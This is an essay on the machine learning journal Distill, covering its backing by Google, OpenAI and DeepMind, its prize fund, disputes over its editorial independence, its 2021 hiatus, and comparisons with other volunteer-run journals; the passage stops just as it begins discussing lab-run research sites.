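# Distill, its backing by AI labs, and the independence of lab-supported research venues

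## What Distill was and what its backers supplied

Distill was a peer-reviewed journal about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. It was published only on the web, and its articles contained interactive diagrams. In one early article, readers can change the settings of t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data on a flat page, and watch the picture change. In another, they can feed examples to a neural network that generates handwriting and see its internal activity in real time.

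Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded Distill. Both worked at Google Brain, an AI research group inside Google. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research publicly backed the journal. Distill was therefore an early lab-backed venue, meaning a journal, site or conference that depends on an AI company for money, staff time, hosting or endorsement. The kind of support matters, because a company that pays an editor's salary has much more influence over a journal than one that publishes a friendly blog post. The labs gave Distill people, prestige and part of a prize fund, but none is on record as paying its running costs.

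Distill's first article dates from September 2016, six months before the journal formally launched on 20 March 2017. The site ran informally for several months before the launch, according to Distill (2018), an update from the editors. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, found the early date odd when he wrote about Distill in June 2018 for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing. On 2 July 2021 the editors announced in Distill (2021) that the journal would take a one-year hiatus, citing burnout among volunteers with conflicting duties. The hiatus became indefinite, as they had warned it might.

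Distill was always small. Its front page lists 30 articles and collections of articles, besides two notices from the editors. Two of the 30, both on neural networks that work with graphs, came out after the hiatus began because the editors had exempted papers already under review. By August 2018, according to the editors, Distill had published 12 papers, averaging 23 citations each, and had more than a million readers. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, though the editors conceded that a high average is easier to reach with so few papers. Many of the articles concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The *Circuits* collection, for example, describes an attempt to reverse engineer a single network in detail. Distill also published an argument by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that AI safety research needs social scientists.

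### How the journal worked

A researcher submits a paper to a journal's editor. If the paper looks promising, the editor asks outside specialists, called reviewers, to criticise it, and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Readers trust the result because they assume the editor and reviewers had no stake in it. A conflict of interest is a tie, such as authorship, employment, money or friendship, that could sway someone judging a paper. Editorial independence is editors' freedom to accept, reject and correct papers without regard to the interests of funders, employers or owners.

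Distill's rules for authors followed this pattern with some changes. Authors built their article as a web page, then emailed the editors after storing it on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Reviewers also wrote their comments there. When Distill published an article, it also published the reviews, which many journals keep private. If a paper was rejected, its authors could decide whether to make the reviews public. Reviewers asked whether the article advanced discussion in the field, was outstandingly clear, and was honest about its results and their weaknesses. The editors expected the process to take between five weeks and four months. After publication, any reader could raise a new objection, and if the author ignored a serious one, Distill might display it in the margin.

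Distill's editors could not handle papers they had written or could not judge objectively. For these papers, they chose an acting editor, a researcher from outside the team and at arm's length from the authors, and recorded that person's name in the review log, which became public if the article was published. The rule mattered because a fair share of Distill's output was editor articles, which one of the journal's editors had written or co-written. The editors added a formal procedure for choosing acting editors only in August 2018. Before then, they had asked members of the steering committee, a group of senior outside figures who advised the journal, to help find someone. The earliest articles went through informal review, with no written policy.

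### The launch and the steering committee

The four organisations behind the launch each published a post on 20 March 2017. In *Distill*, on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) announced "an independent organization" and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators. They planned a journal, prizes for clear explanation, and tools for making interactive articles. Supporting one of these did not necessarily mean supporting the others, and the other three posts are fairly precise about which ones each organisation supported.

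OpenAI offered a committee member and a donor to the prize (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017, in *Distill*). DeepMind's offer was much the same. Mohamed and King (2017), in *Distill*, described the company as a sponsor of the prize and mentioned no payment to the journal. YC Research, a research organisation that belonged to the start-up investor Y Combinator, had a fellow on the committee, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, who also wrote its post. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, explained that the journal had registered with the usual scholarly publishing systems so that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and earn their authors academic credit.

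Distill was made a journal so that its contributors could get academic credit. Carter and Olah complained that many contributions did not count as real academic work because no venue would publish them. The endorsement of three well-known research organisations, along with Google's, could help change that, at least among people who hoped to work for them. This endorsement may have been the most useful thing the labs gave, though it required almost nothing of them.

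Olah had another reason to want a venue that belonged to nobody in particular. He had been self-publishing popular explanations on his own blog. Writing as colah (2017), he explained that a personal blog gives its owner too much credit, and that an organisation's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere. Distill was meant to be neutral, with every author's name and affiliation at the top of the article. A journal that openly belonged to Google would have defeated this purpose.

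The steering committee included Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI, Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind and Nielsen. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher, helped the editors find acting editors. Packt's *Google Distill* (2017), an article for data professionals, adds two people from outside the AI labs: Mike Bostock, creator of the charting software D3, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*.

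It is less clear how much these people decided. Carter and Olah wrote that the committee led Distill. Nielsen, who sat on it, described it as supporting the two founders, whom he called the key people behind "the overall vision and execution". His version fits the later evidence better. The committee's documented duties were finding acting editors and receiving complaints about ethics, and by August 2018 the editors wanted to stop asking it to find acting editors. A seat gave a lab a voice and some visibility, but there is no sign that it gave the lab a say over individual papers.

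Two Google employees started Distill, and OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research lent it their names and some of their people. Later summaries simplify this. A common one credits those three organisations with establishing the journal and omits Google, while Enago's *Distill*, an introduction for researchers from May 2018, credits Google alone with launching it. By 2018, people already disputed whether a journal with this backing was "independent", as both Google's and DeepMind's posts had called it.

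### The Distill Prize

The prize is the only part of the project whose funding amounts are public. Distill's prize rules list an initial endowment of $125,000 and an expected award of $10,000, so the fund could have paid for twelve prizes. The five donors were Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000. The other three gave the remaining $75,000, but the launch posts don't list their individual contributions.

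DeepMind is the only AI company on the donor list. Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, and Dean, who headed Google Brain, are listed as individuals. If the donors gave equal amounts, corporate money made up a fifth of the fund.

Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives the most detailed account of a donor's motives, and classes the March 2017 grant under risks from advanced AI. The foundation hoped to encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems thoroughly, which might make undesirable side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who could write clearly about such systems, expecting them to be more open to thinking about the dangers of AI. Better interpretability was another possible benefit, but a minor consideration. The foundation put the chance that the prize would run just as well without its money at 60%, less well at 30%,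 and not at all at 10%. It expected to help more by handling the administration than by giving money.

The prize was open to work from any venue and was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. Anderson mistook it for a reward for the best Distill papers and wondered how that could work when editors had written so many of them, but this objection fails under the published rules.

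The separation was weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Olah edited the journal and gave a fifth of the prize money. When the award ran late, the journal's editors apologised and referred to "our evaluation of the content", as if the judging were their responsibility.

The prize rules provided for annual awards from 2018, with decisions by the end of February. In August 2018 the editors reported 59 submissions and no winner. Several entries were lecture series many hours long, which the organisers had not expected and had no good way to assess. The editors also blamed their own perfectionism. They set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018.

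Probably no one ever won the prize. Distill's list of publications continues for another three years with no announcement of a winner, and the editors did not mention the prize when they announced the hiatus. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the site's overview page, still advertises the $10,000 prizes above a notice that the journal has stopped. It is unclear what happened to the $125,000.

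### Who paid for the journal

No launch post, grant record or editorial notice shows a lab paying the journal's running costs, but this is weak evidence that no lab did. Anderson found no record of the journal's nominal publisher, the "Distill Working Group", as a legal entity, and if it was never one, it would not have filed accounts. He also emailed the editors and a member of the committee, and got no reply.

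Still, Distill probably had few expenses. It printed nothing, kept its articles and reviews on GitHub, and didn't pay its editors. Anderson reported that Google owned the journal's web domain. A domain name usually costs only a few dollars a year, but owning it was more significant as a form of control, because the owner decides what readers find there. Anderson gave no instance of Google using that power.

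The larger contribution was indirect. Google paid the salaries of both founding editors and, by Anderson's account, that of Arvind Satyanarayan, who joined them as an editor in 2018. Olah later left Google for OpenAI, and Satyanarayan left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Officially, none of these salaries paid for editing, which the editors did on top of their normal research work. But the editors told prospective authors that a good Distill article often took more than 100 hours to write, and when an editor wrote one about research done at Google or OpenAI, some of those hours presumably fell within the working day. Nobody has published an estimate of what this paid time was worth, but given what leading AI labs pay their researchers, it could easily have exceeded the whole prize fund.

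## Whether Distill was editorially independent

In March 2017 Carter and Olah described Distill as an independent organisation. Fifteen months later, in The Scholarly Kitchen, Kent Anderson replied that this seemed to have no basis. To him Distill looked like a house journal, the kind that a company publishes as its own, mainly for its own researchers' work. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a journal can be independent in at least four ways:

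1. Legal existence: the journal belongs to an organisation of its own, which can own property, sign contracts and replace the editors.
2. Money: no single interested party can close the journal by withdrawing its funds.
3. Employment: the editors' employer has no stake in the papers they judge.
4. Decisions: the person who accepts or rejects a paper has no conflict of interest.

Only the test of decisions measures editorial independence directly, while the others measure how easily someone could interfere with it. Distill failed the tests of legal existence and employment but passed the test of money, mainly because it needed so little. It handled individual papers better than Anderson acknowledged, though the public record has gaps.

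### Anderson's case

By June 2018 Distill had published ten pieces, which Anderson classed as seven papers, two commentaries and a visualisation. He counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google (16 at Google Brain, three at Google Cloud and two elsewhere in the company), and wrote that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. He also cited the lack of a legal entity, the Google-owned web domain and his unanswered emails. Anderson was tempted to write Distill off as a corporate vanity journal, and he advised its editors to separate it from their employer.

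Anderson's figure of twelve is misleading because he counted authorships rather than people. The twelve authorships belong to three editors: Olah with six articles, Carter with five and Satyanarayan with one. The bylines on Distill's front page list 15 people for those ten articles, with 28 authorships between them, two more than Anderson found. Editors therefore made up a fifth of the authors, not nearly half, as Anderson wrote. Satyanarayan became an editor only in May 2018, two months after his article appeared.

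Anderson's complaint was sound, but the statistic was poor, and a count by article supports the complaint better. As of June 2018, Olah or Carter, both founding editors, had helped to write seven of Distill's ten articles.

His figure for Google has the same flaw. All three editors worked at Google Brain, and they supplied 12 of the 21 Google authorships. Without them, Google still accounts for nine of the remaining 14. Two Google researchers started this unusual journal, so it isn't surprising that many of its first authors were their colleagues. Anderson thought such a journal would naturally emerge where many AI professionals worked. But when a journal draws most of its authors from one company, outsiders need evidence that it is neutral.

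Anderson's account of Google's motive is conjecture, and he cited no document or Google employee to support it. He suggested that Google kept quiet about its role because owning a journal would make it a media company rather than a platform, exposing it to a publisher's legal liabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the launch, which two Google employees announced on Google's research blog. Anderson was more persuasive in the comments under his article. When a reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals, he answered that those companies had put their names on them. Readers can make allowances for a company's influence when its name is on the cover. Distill didn't carry a company's name, although each article listed its authors' affiliations.

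The unanswered emails are weak evidence of evasion. Two months later the editors reported in Distill that they were severely over capacity, which explains the lack of reply at least as well.

Anderson found Distill's use of GitHub for peer review intriguing, but he also did not mention its use of acting editors, which is a point in its favor. By the time he wrote, someone other than the regular editors had handled at least two of the articles by editors that he counted.

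He also had an interest in the matter. He was chief executive of RedLink, had been publisher at *Science*, and had spent his career in the kind of organisation that Distill proposed to do without. His recommendations included an editorial board, a management layer and "more of the things publishers do". The article gives his full career at the end, and none of this makes his figures wrong, but his account deserves the same caution as a Distill editor's account of Distill.

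### Legal existence and money

Distill's own pages support Anderson on the legal question. Its *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes the Distill Working Group as a group of machine learning researchers based mainly in San Francisco and mentions no company, charity or other legal form. Distill had an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use for periodicals, and advertised its registration with the Library of Congress, but Anderson rightly called this a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete.

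The lack of a legal body mattered because nobody clearly had authority over the founding editors. A journal that belongs to a learned society has officers who can overrule or dismiss an editor. Distill had a steering committee, but its known duties were minor, and there is no sign that it could remove anyone.

Google owned Distill's domain and could have taken the site down, but it could not have suppressed the articles. Distill required every author to publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and republish an article with credit to its authors. The Internet Archive also kept copies.

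Distill depended on its editors' unpaid time and had little funding that anyone could withdraw. If Google had objected in 2017 to Olah and Carter spending time on it, Distill would probably have stopped.

Both founders left Google, and the journal continued. Olah was still a research scientist at Google Brain in March 2018, when Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* on Google's blog. Two years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed both founders at OpenAI. Distill published articles before, during and after these moves, so it relied not on Google alone but on the willingness of AI labs to employ people who worked on the journal in their spare time.

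### The editors' employers

The moves changed which company had a stake in Distill's papers. Until 2018 it was Google. In March 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) announced a new Distill article on Google's blog as joint work with colleagues at OpenAI, presumably including Olah. For a time, then, the founding editors seem to have worked for different labs, and both labs had an interest in the same article. By March 2020, OpenAI had the stake. *Zoom In*, which introduces the *Circuits* collection, has six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI and two of whom had founded Distill.

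An admired article raises a lab's standing and attracts recruits, though the lab seldom stands to gain direct sales from it. Distill told prospective authors that its articles reached tens of thousands of readers. Satyanarayan's move to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the journal an editor outside the AI companies, but the founders still worked at them.

There is no evidence that Google or OpenAI pressured an editor, and Anderson gave no example of a paper that either company got accepted or rejected. But an editor can know which papers an employer would like published without being told.

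### Who judged the editors' papers

Distill's main protection against conflicts of interest was to assign an editor's own paper to an acting editor at arm's length from the authors. Distill regarded other relationships between editors and authors as inevitable in a small field, and its rules required editors to disclose them.

These rules did not define "arm's length" or mention employers. An editor at OpenAI could therefore handle a paper by another OpenAI researcher if the editor felt able to be objective and disclosed the connection.

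The formal procedure for choosing acting editors dates from August 2018, two months after Anderson's article, but he may not have prompted it. The editors explained in Distill that conflicts of interest had become so common that they no longer wanted to trouble the steering committee each time. They did not mention Anderson, who had himself reported that they were already revising their approach to peer review and had invited public comment. The revised policy lets Distill's editors choose the acting editor, which on paper is a weaker safeguard than having a committee member help to find one.

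Three articles by editors show how the system worked. In the earliest, *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described pictures that reveal what parts of a neural network respond to. They thanked Goodfellow for handling the review, wrote that they could not have published without him, and listed three anonymous reviews. Goodfellow already had a professional connection to Olah. The article cites a 2016 paper on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, that the two had written with 38 other people.

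Both founding editors and Satyanarayan co-wrote the next article. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) thanked Justin Gilmer for stepping in as acting editor. Two of the three reviewers, Qiqi Yan and Guillaume Alain, signed their reviews. Gilmer was again only modestly independent of the article's authors. The article cites two papers that he had co-written, and his co-authors on them included Jason Yosinski and Martin Wattenberg, who had both given the article's authors detailed feedback.

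A year later, Phillip Isola filled the same role for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). David Bau signed his review, and the other two reviewers remained anonymous. Satyanarayan was an editor by then and not an author of the paper, so he could have handled it. But he had given the authors feedback on the draft, and Distill chose someone outside its own team.

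Connections like Gilmer's and Goodfellow's are ordinary in a specialised field, where anyone competent to judge a paper has probably met its authors or is cited in it. But they do show that Distill's reviewers could be fairly close to the people whose work they reviewed. Even so, an outside reviewer with a reputation to protect is a real check, and the signed reviews let readers see who had examined the work.

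Not every article by an editor has a public record of review. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, December 2017) names no acting editor and lists no reviews in its closing notes. Carter was a founding editor of Distill, and Nielsen was a member of its steering committee. Distill's rules allow it to publish commentary without peer review if it marks the piece clearly. Someone may well have reviewed this essay, but the notes don't show whether anyone did.

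### How much the founders published

Readers can check on Distill's front page how much of the journal its founders wrote. The count here excludes the two editorial notices and treats each thread (Distill's word for a growing collection of related articles) as one entry.

| Period | Entries | With Olah or Carter as an author | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August 2018 update | 12 | 8 | 67% |
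| After the August 2018 update | 18 | 5 | 28% |

Most of the fall in the founders' share of entries came from an increase in other people's work. Entries without a founder as an author rose from four to 13, while entries with one dropped from eight to five over a somewhat longer period. The new procedure for acting editors may have had nothing to do with the change.

The table gives a minimum, because Distill had other editors. In July 2021 Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam helped Olah draft the announcement of the journal's hiatus, and presumably belonged to the editorial team. Adding these three and Satyanarayan raises the later figure only from five to six, because they wrote nearly everything they published in Distill with Olah. The treatment of threads matters more, because *Circuits* counts once in the table but contains several articles. Counting articles individually could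 give quite different figures.

A larger problem is that nobody outside the journal knows how many papers it received. If the founders wrote most of the suitable papers in 2017, a fair editor would have published mostly their work. A high share of articles by editors is a reason to look at how the journal reviewed them, but it does not by itself show whether the editors did each other favours.

### A paper from OpenAI

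The byline count also misses papers by an editor's colleagues. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses ways of teaching AI systems what people want by asking people questions. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue and a human decides who is right. Debate can only work if people are good judges, so the paper proposes experiments in which humans play the machines' parts. Both authors worked at OpenAI, and Irving had helped devise debate. Neither was a Distill editor, but Olah, who was, had probably joined OpenAI by then.

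OpenAI had a clear interest in the paper. Irving and Askell announced it on 19 February 2019 in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, where they invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs at the company. The paper itself is less partisan than a recruitment notice. In it, they named DeepMind and a research centre at Berkeley among the other institutions doing related work, explained at length why the experiments might fail, and warned readers not to treat their sample debate as real data.

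Satyanarayan, who handled the review, was a sensible choice because he had come to Distill through Google and has no known tie to OpenAI. Carter and Ludwig Schubert gave the authors extensive help with structure, diagrams and formatting. So a founding editor was improving the paper while a fellow editor oversaw its review. Six months earlier, the editors had complained of having to mentor authors and judge their work at the same time, but for this paper, at least, different people did the two jobs.

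Irving and Askell's article ends without a list of reviews, unlike the three editor articles that had acting editors. It identifies who ran the review but not who the reviewers were or what they objected to. Under Distill's rules, any reviews belong in the discussion threads of the paper's public GitHub repository. The paper by OpenAI staff therefore includes less information about its review than papers by the editors. That may be an accident of formatting, but it also fits Distill's rules, which dealt in detail with authorship and hardly at all with employment.

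### The editors' defence

When the editors announced the hiatus in Distill in July 2021, they acknowledged that people sometimes pointed to editors' articles as a sign of corruption. The editors believed these articles were one of the good things about the journal. Few researchers cared deeply about interactive explanation, so those who did tended both to write for Distill and to help run it. Some, like Satyanarayan, wrote for it before they became editors. Each editor's article had taken an immense amount of work, and the editors saw the results as a service to readers. They had still held back several of their own articles because of how publication would look. They concluded that if a journal "turns a public good into an appearance of corruption", it may be the wrong structure for the work.

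This is a good argument for publishing the articles somewhere, but a weaker one for publishing them in a journal that their authors ran, because readers take a journal's acceptance as a sign that someone disinterested approved the work. The evidence that readers were grateful was also thin. The editors had received kind informal comments, and suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. The withheld articles are stronger evidence in the editors' favor, because editors who wanted Distill mainly as an outlet for themselves would have had little reason to hold anything back.

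There is no public record of those articles, and usually none of the papers that Distill rejected, since few authors advertise a rejection. In their 2018 update the editors gave figures for readers, citations and published papers, but not for rejections. The surviving logs can help a reader judge whether an editor's paper received serious criticism before it appeared, but not whether a stranger's paper of the same quality would have been accepted, or whether Distill ever turned away work that was awkward for Google or OpenAI.

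## Why the editors stopped in 2021

Distill's editors blamed the journal format in the post that announced the hiatus. Running a journal had given them unpaid duties that conflicted, and they had come to doubt that the journal's status did much good. They did not mention sponsor pressure or a loss of funding. They did refer to "political concerns", but the example they gave was criticism of articles by editors.

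This is the editors' own account, and people who worked at AI labs might have hesitated to criticise one in public. But they had made the same complaints, about workload and conflicting roles, in Distill in August 2018, so they did not invent them three years later to excuse the closure.

### The founding theory

The editors wrote in Distill that they had meant the journal to be an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. They had thought researchers would produce more interactive articles if a journal's approval won those articles academic credit.

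This theory made Distill stricter than a website needed to be. The editors refused articles that closely resembled something already formally published elsewhere, because they didn't want Distill to look like a place for blog posts accompanying real papers.

By 2021 the editors no longer believed that a journal would help authors get credit for work in unusual formats. They thought open-minded institutions gave credit for good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored unusual formats even in a journal. They had also decided that what held authors back, more than the lack of a venue, was the enormous effort and rare combination of scientific and design skill the articles required. These were impressions from four years of experience, and the editors cited no survey of authors or hiring committees.

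Later events support what the editors said about the effort and skill Distill required. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, found no successor to Distill and observed that each article had needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The editors had also worried that Distill's existence was discouraging others from starting something better. If that had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have tried within four years of the closure.

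Oderinwale partly disagrees with the editors about academic credit. Academics are often too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, and the usual measures of research, such as the h-index (a score based on how often other papers cite a researcher's work), are poorly suited to interactive articles. Both views could be right, since a journal with 30 articles could hardly change how universities promote people, but credit may still matter a great deal to those who want promotion. Oderinwale expects platforms like Distill to attract mainly researchers outside universities until academic credit changes, and the many Google employees among Distill's early authors fit that prediction.

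The editors still thought Distill had done good by mentoring authors, providing a template for web articles, producing articles by its own team, and giving authors encouragement and a community, though none of these requires a journal.

### Conflicting roles

Mentoring authors caused the most trouble. Few researchers could design the kind of article Distill wanted, so the editors helped with diagrams, prose and structure, spending more than 50 hours on some early articles. The editor who had helped then had to accept or reject the article. After weeks of work, an editor would naturally want it to succeed, and an author who had followed the editor's advice might reasonably expect it to be accepted. In 2018 the editors described these dual roles as "paralyzing" and said some authors had received slow, indecisive reviews.

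The editors dropped their mentorship policy that August and committed to judging complete articles as submitted. This only partly helped, because each article still needed significant work from them in 2021. Mentoring people through a journal was also inefficient. Advice is most useful early in a project, but authors usually came to Distill after the foundations of their article were set. And because anyone could submit, the editors could not choose a few people who shared their interests, as mentors normally do.

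Sometimes an editor helped so much that the authors offered to make the editor a co-author. Co-authorship would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but a co-author could not judge the paper independently. Another editor could take over the decision, but Distill would then be publishing one more article by an editor, and critics already thought it published too many. The editor had to either turn down the credit or damage the journal's reputation.

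The editors also wanted to write their own articles, but as editors of a supposedly neutral venue they felt obliged to hold some back.

### Burnout and the hours behind it

Several volunteers burned out, and the editors attributed this partly to conflicting goals and impossible standards. They had imagined a fast review process in which editors worked closely with authors, but as they tired, it became slow and much like any other journal's. They also found it hard to decide how much they owed each author, so they always felt they were falling short. They chose to stop rather than publish work they had edited less well.

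In their 2018 update, the editors wrote that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Distill had published 12 papers by then, which gives a rough estimate of 240 to 960 hours over about two years. A full-time employee works around 3,800 hours in two years, so mentoring took between 6% and 25% of one full-time post. Split between the two founders, the upper figure is about five hours a week each.

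The estimate may be too high, because Olah or Carter co-wrote eight of the 12 papers and did not need mentoring on their own work. Mentoring for the other four would have taken between 80 and 320 hours. But the estimate leaves out rejected papers, the search for reviewers, software maintenance, the Distill Prize entries and the founders' own writing. At 100 hours per article, the eight papers they co-wrote would have taken them and their co-authors 800 hours in total.

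These omissions could make the true total much larger. Still, many volunteers can manage five hours a week on top of a research job, so the hours alone probably don't explain the burnout. The editors' own explanation is more convincing: the work had no clear limit, and doing one part well made another harder.

### Whether a paid editor would have helped

In their 2021 post, the editors did not discuss hiring anyone. The $125,000 in the prize fund could have paid for a quarter-time editor for several years at an ordinary academic salary, although its donors had given the money for something else.

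A paid editor could have found reviewers, chased late reviews and answered authors. With more staff, one person could have mentored an author while another decided whether to accept the paper, as happened with Irving and Askell's paper in 2019. Reviews would have been faster, and the volunteers would have had less to do.

The right person would have been hard to find, though. The job required someone who understood machine learning, had a good eye for design, and could tell an eminent researcher that a diagram didn't work. Most people like that already had research jobs they enjoyed, and few would have left one for a part-time post at a small journal. A junior editor would have needed training, which would have taken up more of the founders' time at first.

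The founders were also reluctant to give up control. In 2018 they had planned to recruit more editors and eventually cover other disciplines, but they wanted only people who deeply shared Distill's values. In 2021 they considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it because they felt protective of its "weird and idiosyncratic vision". Money would not have changed this, persuaded conservative universities to respect interactive articles, or let the editors publish their own work in Distill without suspicion. If an AI lab had paid the salary, critics would have had a new and better reason to question the journal's independence.

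A paid editor would probably have kept Distill going for longer. But its founders no longer believed in its main purpose, and hiring an editor was unlikely to change their minds.

### Volunteer journals that lasted

Volunteer journals often close. Björk, Shen and Laakso (2016), in *A longitudinal study of independent scholar-published open access journals*, followed 250 free online journals that academics had founded before 2002. In 2014, 51% were still publishing. Closures were most common when journals were six to nine years old, and Distill stopped a little before it was five. Björk and colleagues also repeated an earlier warning that such journals depend very heavily on their editor's personal involvement.

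The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which began in 2000, shows that volunteers in Distill's field can keep a journal running for decades. In *An efficient journal*, Shieber (2012) estimated its direct costs at about $6.50 per article. Its editors worked unpaid, authors did their own typesetting, and the few authors who needed a lot of help with their English had to pay for it themselves. Shieber was answering Kent Anderson, who later criticized Distill and who had assumed that JMLR must pay its editors. Anderson was wrong about that, but he discovered that the journal had lost its tax-exempt status, and its founder, Leslie Kaelbling, admitted that she had lost track of the paperwork. Shieber had an interest in JMLR, since his one-man company sold its printed edition.

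JMLR spreads its work over many people. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journal published 290 papers in 2021 with 1,938 reviewers and 133 action editors, senior researchers who find reviewers for a paper and decide whether to accept it. The only paid worker was a part-time editorial assistant. Even with this many people, the journal was under strain. The average action editor handled 11.7 submissions in 2020, up from 4.5 in 2010, and in 2021 authors typically waited 187 days for their first reviews. Distill had aimed to finish the whole process within four months. JMLR kept going partly by letting authors wait, which Distill's editors considered a failure.

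JMLR has also changed its leaders several times. Lawrence Saul succeeded Kaelbling as editor-in-chief, and in 2013 Bernhard Schölkopf and a co-editor took over from Saul. Schölkopf stepped down after more than eight years. In *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, Schölkopf (2021) admitted that the work had sometimes been "a chore", but he left two experienced successors in charge.

*Quantum*, a physics journal that started in 2016, the same year as Distill's first article, planned for turnover from the beginning. More than 130 people answered its first call for editors, and its steering board chose 40. Its *People* page now lists 88, and the journal keeps others in reserve for when an editor retires or a subject gets too busy. A non-profit organisation supports the journal but takes no part in decisions about papers. The steering board's 35 members select the editors and have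 the final say on all important matters, which gives them far more power than Distill's committee seems to have had. A few editors work for IBM and Amazon, but so many others work elsewhere that *Quantum* depends much less on any one employer than Distill did.

*Quantum* pays two management assistants, hired in 2017 and 2020. Authors' fees help to cover its costs. They began at €200, or €100 at a discount, and authors could have them waived for any reason. JessRiedel, a physicist who is helping to start a journal on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), puts the current fee at about $700 and says waivers are still very easy to get. *Quantum*'s founders recognised that fees also create a conflict of interest, because handling every submission cost the journal money but only accepted papers brought any in, so a shortage of funds would create pressure to accept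 more. To reduce that risk, they sought several sources of income and published the journal's accounts.

Both journals have an easier task than Distill had, because their authors mostly submit conventional papers that they already know how to write, and their editors don't have to spend 50 hours redesigning diagrams. Distill might have lasted if it had recruited dozens of editors and stopped helping authors, but its founders would have had little reason to run such a journal.

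### Self-publication

The editors recommended that most authors publish their own work, either on a website made for a single article or on a "Distill Arxiv" that did not yet exist. The name refers to arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers without a journal's approval. The editors admired *World Models*, a 2018 article by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which used Distill's template on its own site. Such a site belongs to no single author or company, so it can provide the neutral venue that Olah had wanted from a journal.

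Self-publication is fast and lets authors use any format they like. The editors also thought that informal comments from colleagues were often more useful than official reviews, because authors have a strong reason to collect comments quickly and colleagues are trying to help rather than decide whether to accept the paper. Formal reviewers spend a lot of time on papers that only a few specialists will read, and the editors wanted to save formal review for important or controversial work. They had found that reviewers put in far more effort when Distill published discussions of such work.

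Informal review works best for authors who have knowledgeable friends. It also means that no outsider decides whether the work is published. Authors choose whom to ask and can ignore the answers, and readers may never learn what the critics said. When researchers at an AI lab write about their employer's systems, the people they ask may well be colleagues. Distill's acting editors were sometimes close to the authors, but they could reject a paper. The editors acknowledged that journal review can catch errors and help junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. They doubted that it did either very well, but offered little evidence that informal review does better.

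There are practical drawbacks too. Oderinwale points out that a permanent identifier, which makes an article easier to cite and find, requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep. Distill handled these for its authors.

ArXiv has also become less open to some of the work that Distill published. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). A year later arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and attributed part of the increase to AI tools. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around the limit by having different members submit. The limit would hardly affect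 someone who spends 100 hours on an article. But the increase in submissions weakens the editors' case, because readers with more papers to choose from have more need of someone to check them.

Some venues now offer a compromise in which they accept interactive work but someone other than the author decides what to include. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, has a track for blog posts that explain or reinterpret existing research. The track ran for the fourth time in 2025, and ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* invited entries for 2026. Authors build their posts as web pages before review, and ICLR's *A more open process* recommends *World Models* as an example of how to do this anonymously. Distill's editors had also suggested that authors consider VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualisation. VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* announced a meeting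 for November 2025. These venues are probably better than self-publication for authors who want an independent judgement.

As of December 2026, Distill remains on indefinite hiatus and accepts no submissions. Its articles are still online, and its template is open source, so anyone can use it to publish in the same style.

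## How later alignment venues handle lab money and staff

Distill's editors advised most authors to publish their own work, and AI labs do this on their own websites. There is also a new journal, *The Alignment Journal*, in which MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that anyone could now submit a paper. The table compares lab websites with the journal on the four tests of independence, which Distill passed only in part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the example lab.

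| Test | Anthropic's research sites | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Part of Anthropic | Part of another organisation, with plans to become an independent non-profit |
| Money | Depend on Anthropic | A pooled fund paid for the first year; no AI lab is a named funder |
| Employment | Anthropic employs the people in charge | One of eight senior editors appears to work at an AI lab |
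| Decisions | Anthropic decides what appears | Senior editors decide, but the journal had not settled its conflict-of-interest rules before launch |

### Publishing on a lab's own site

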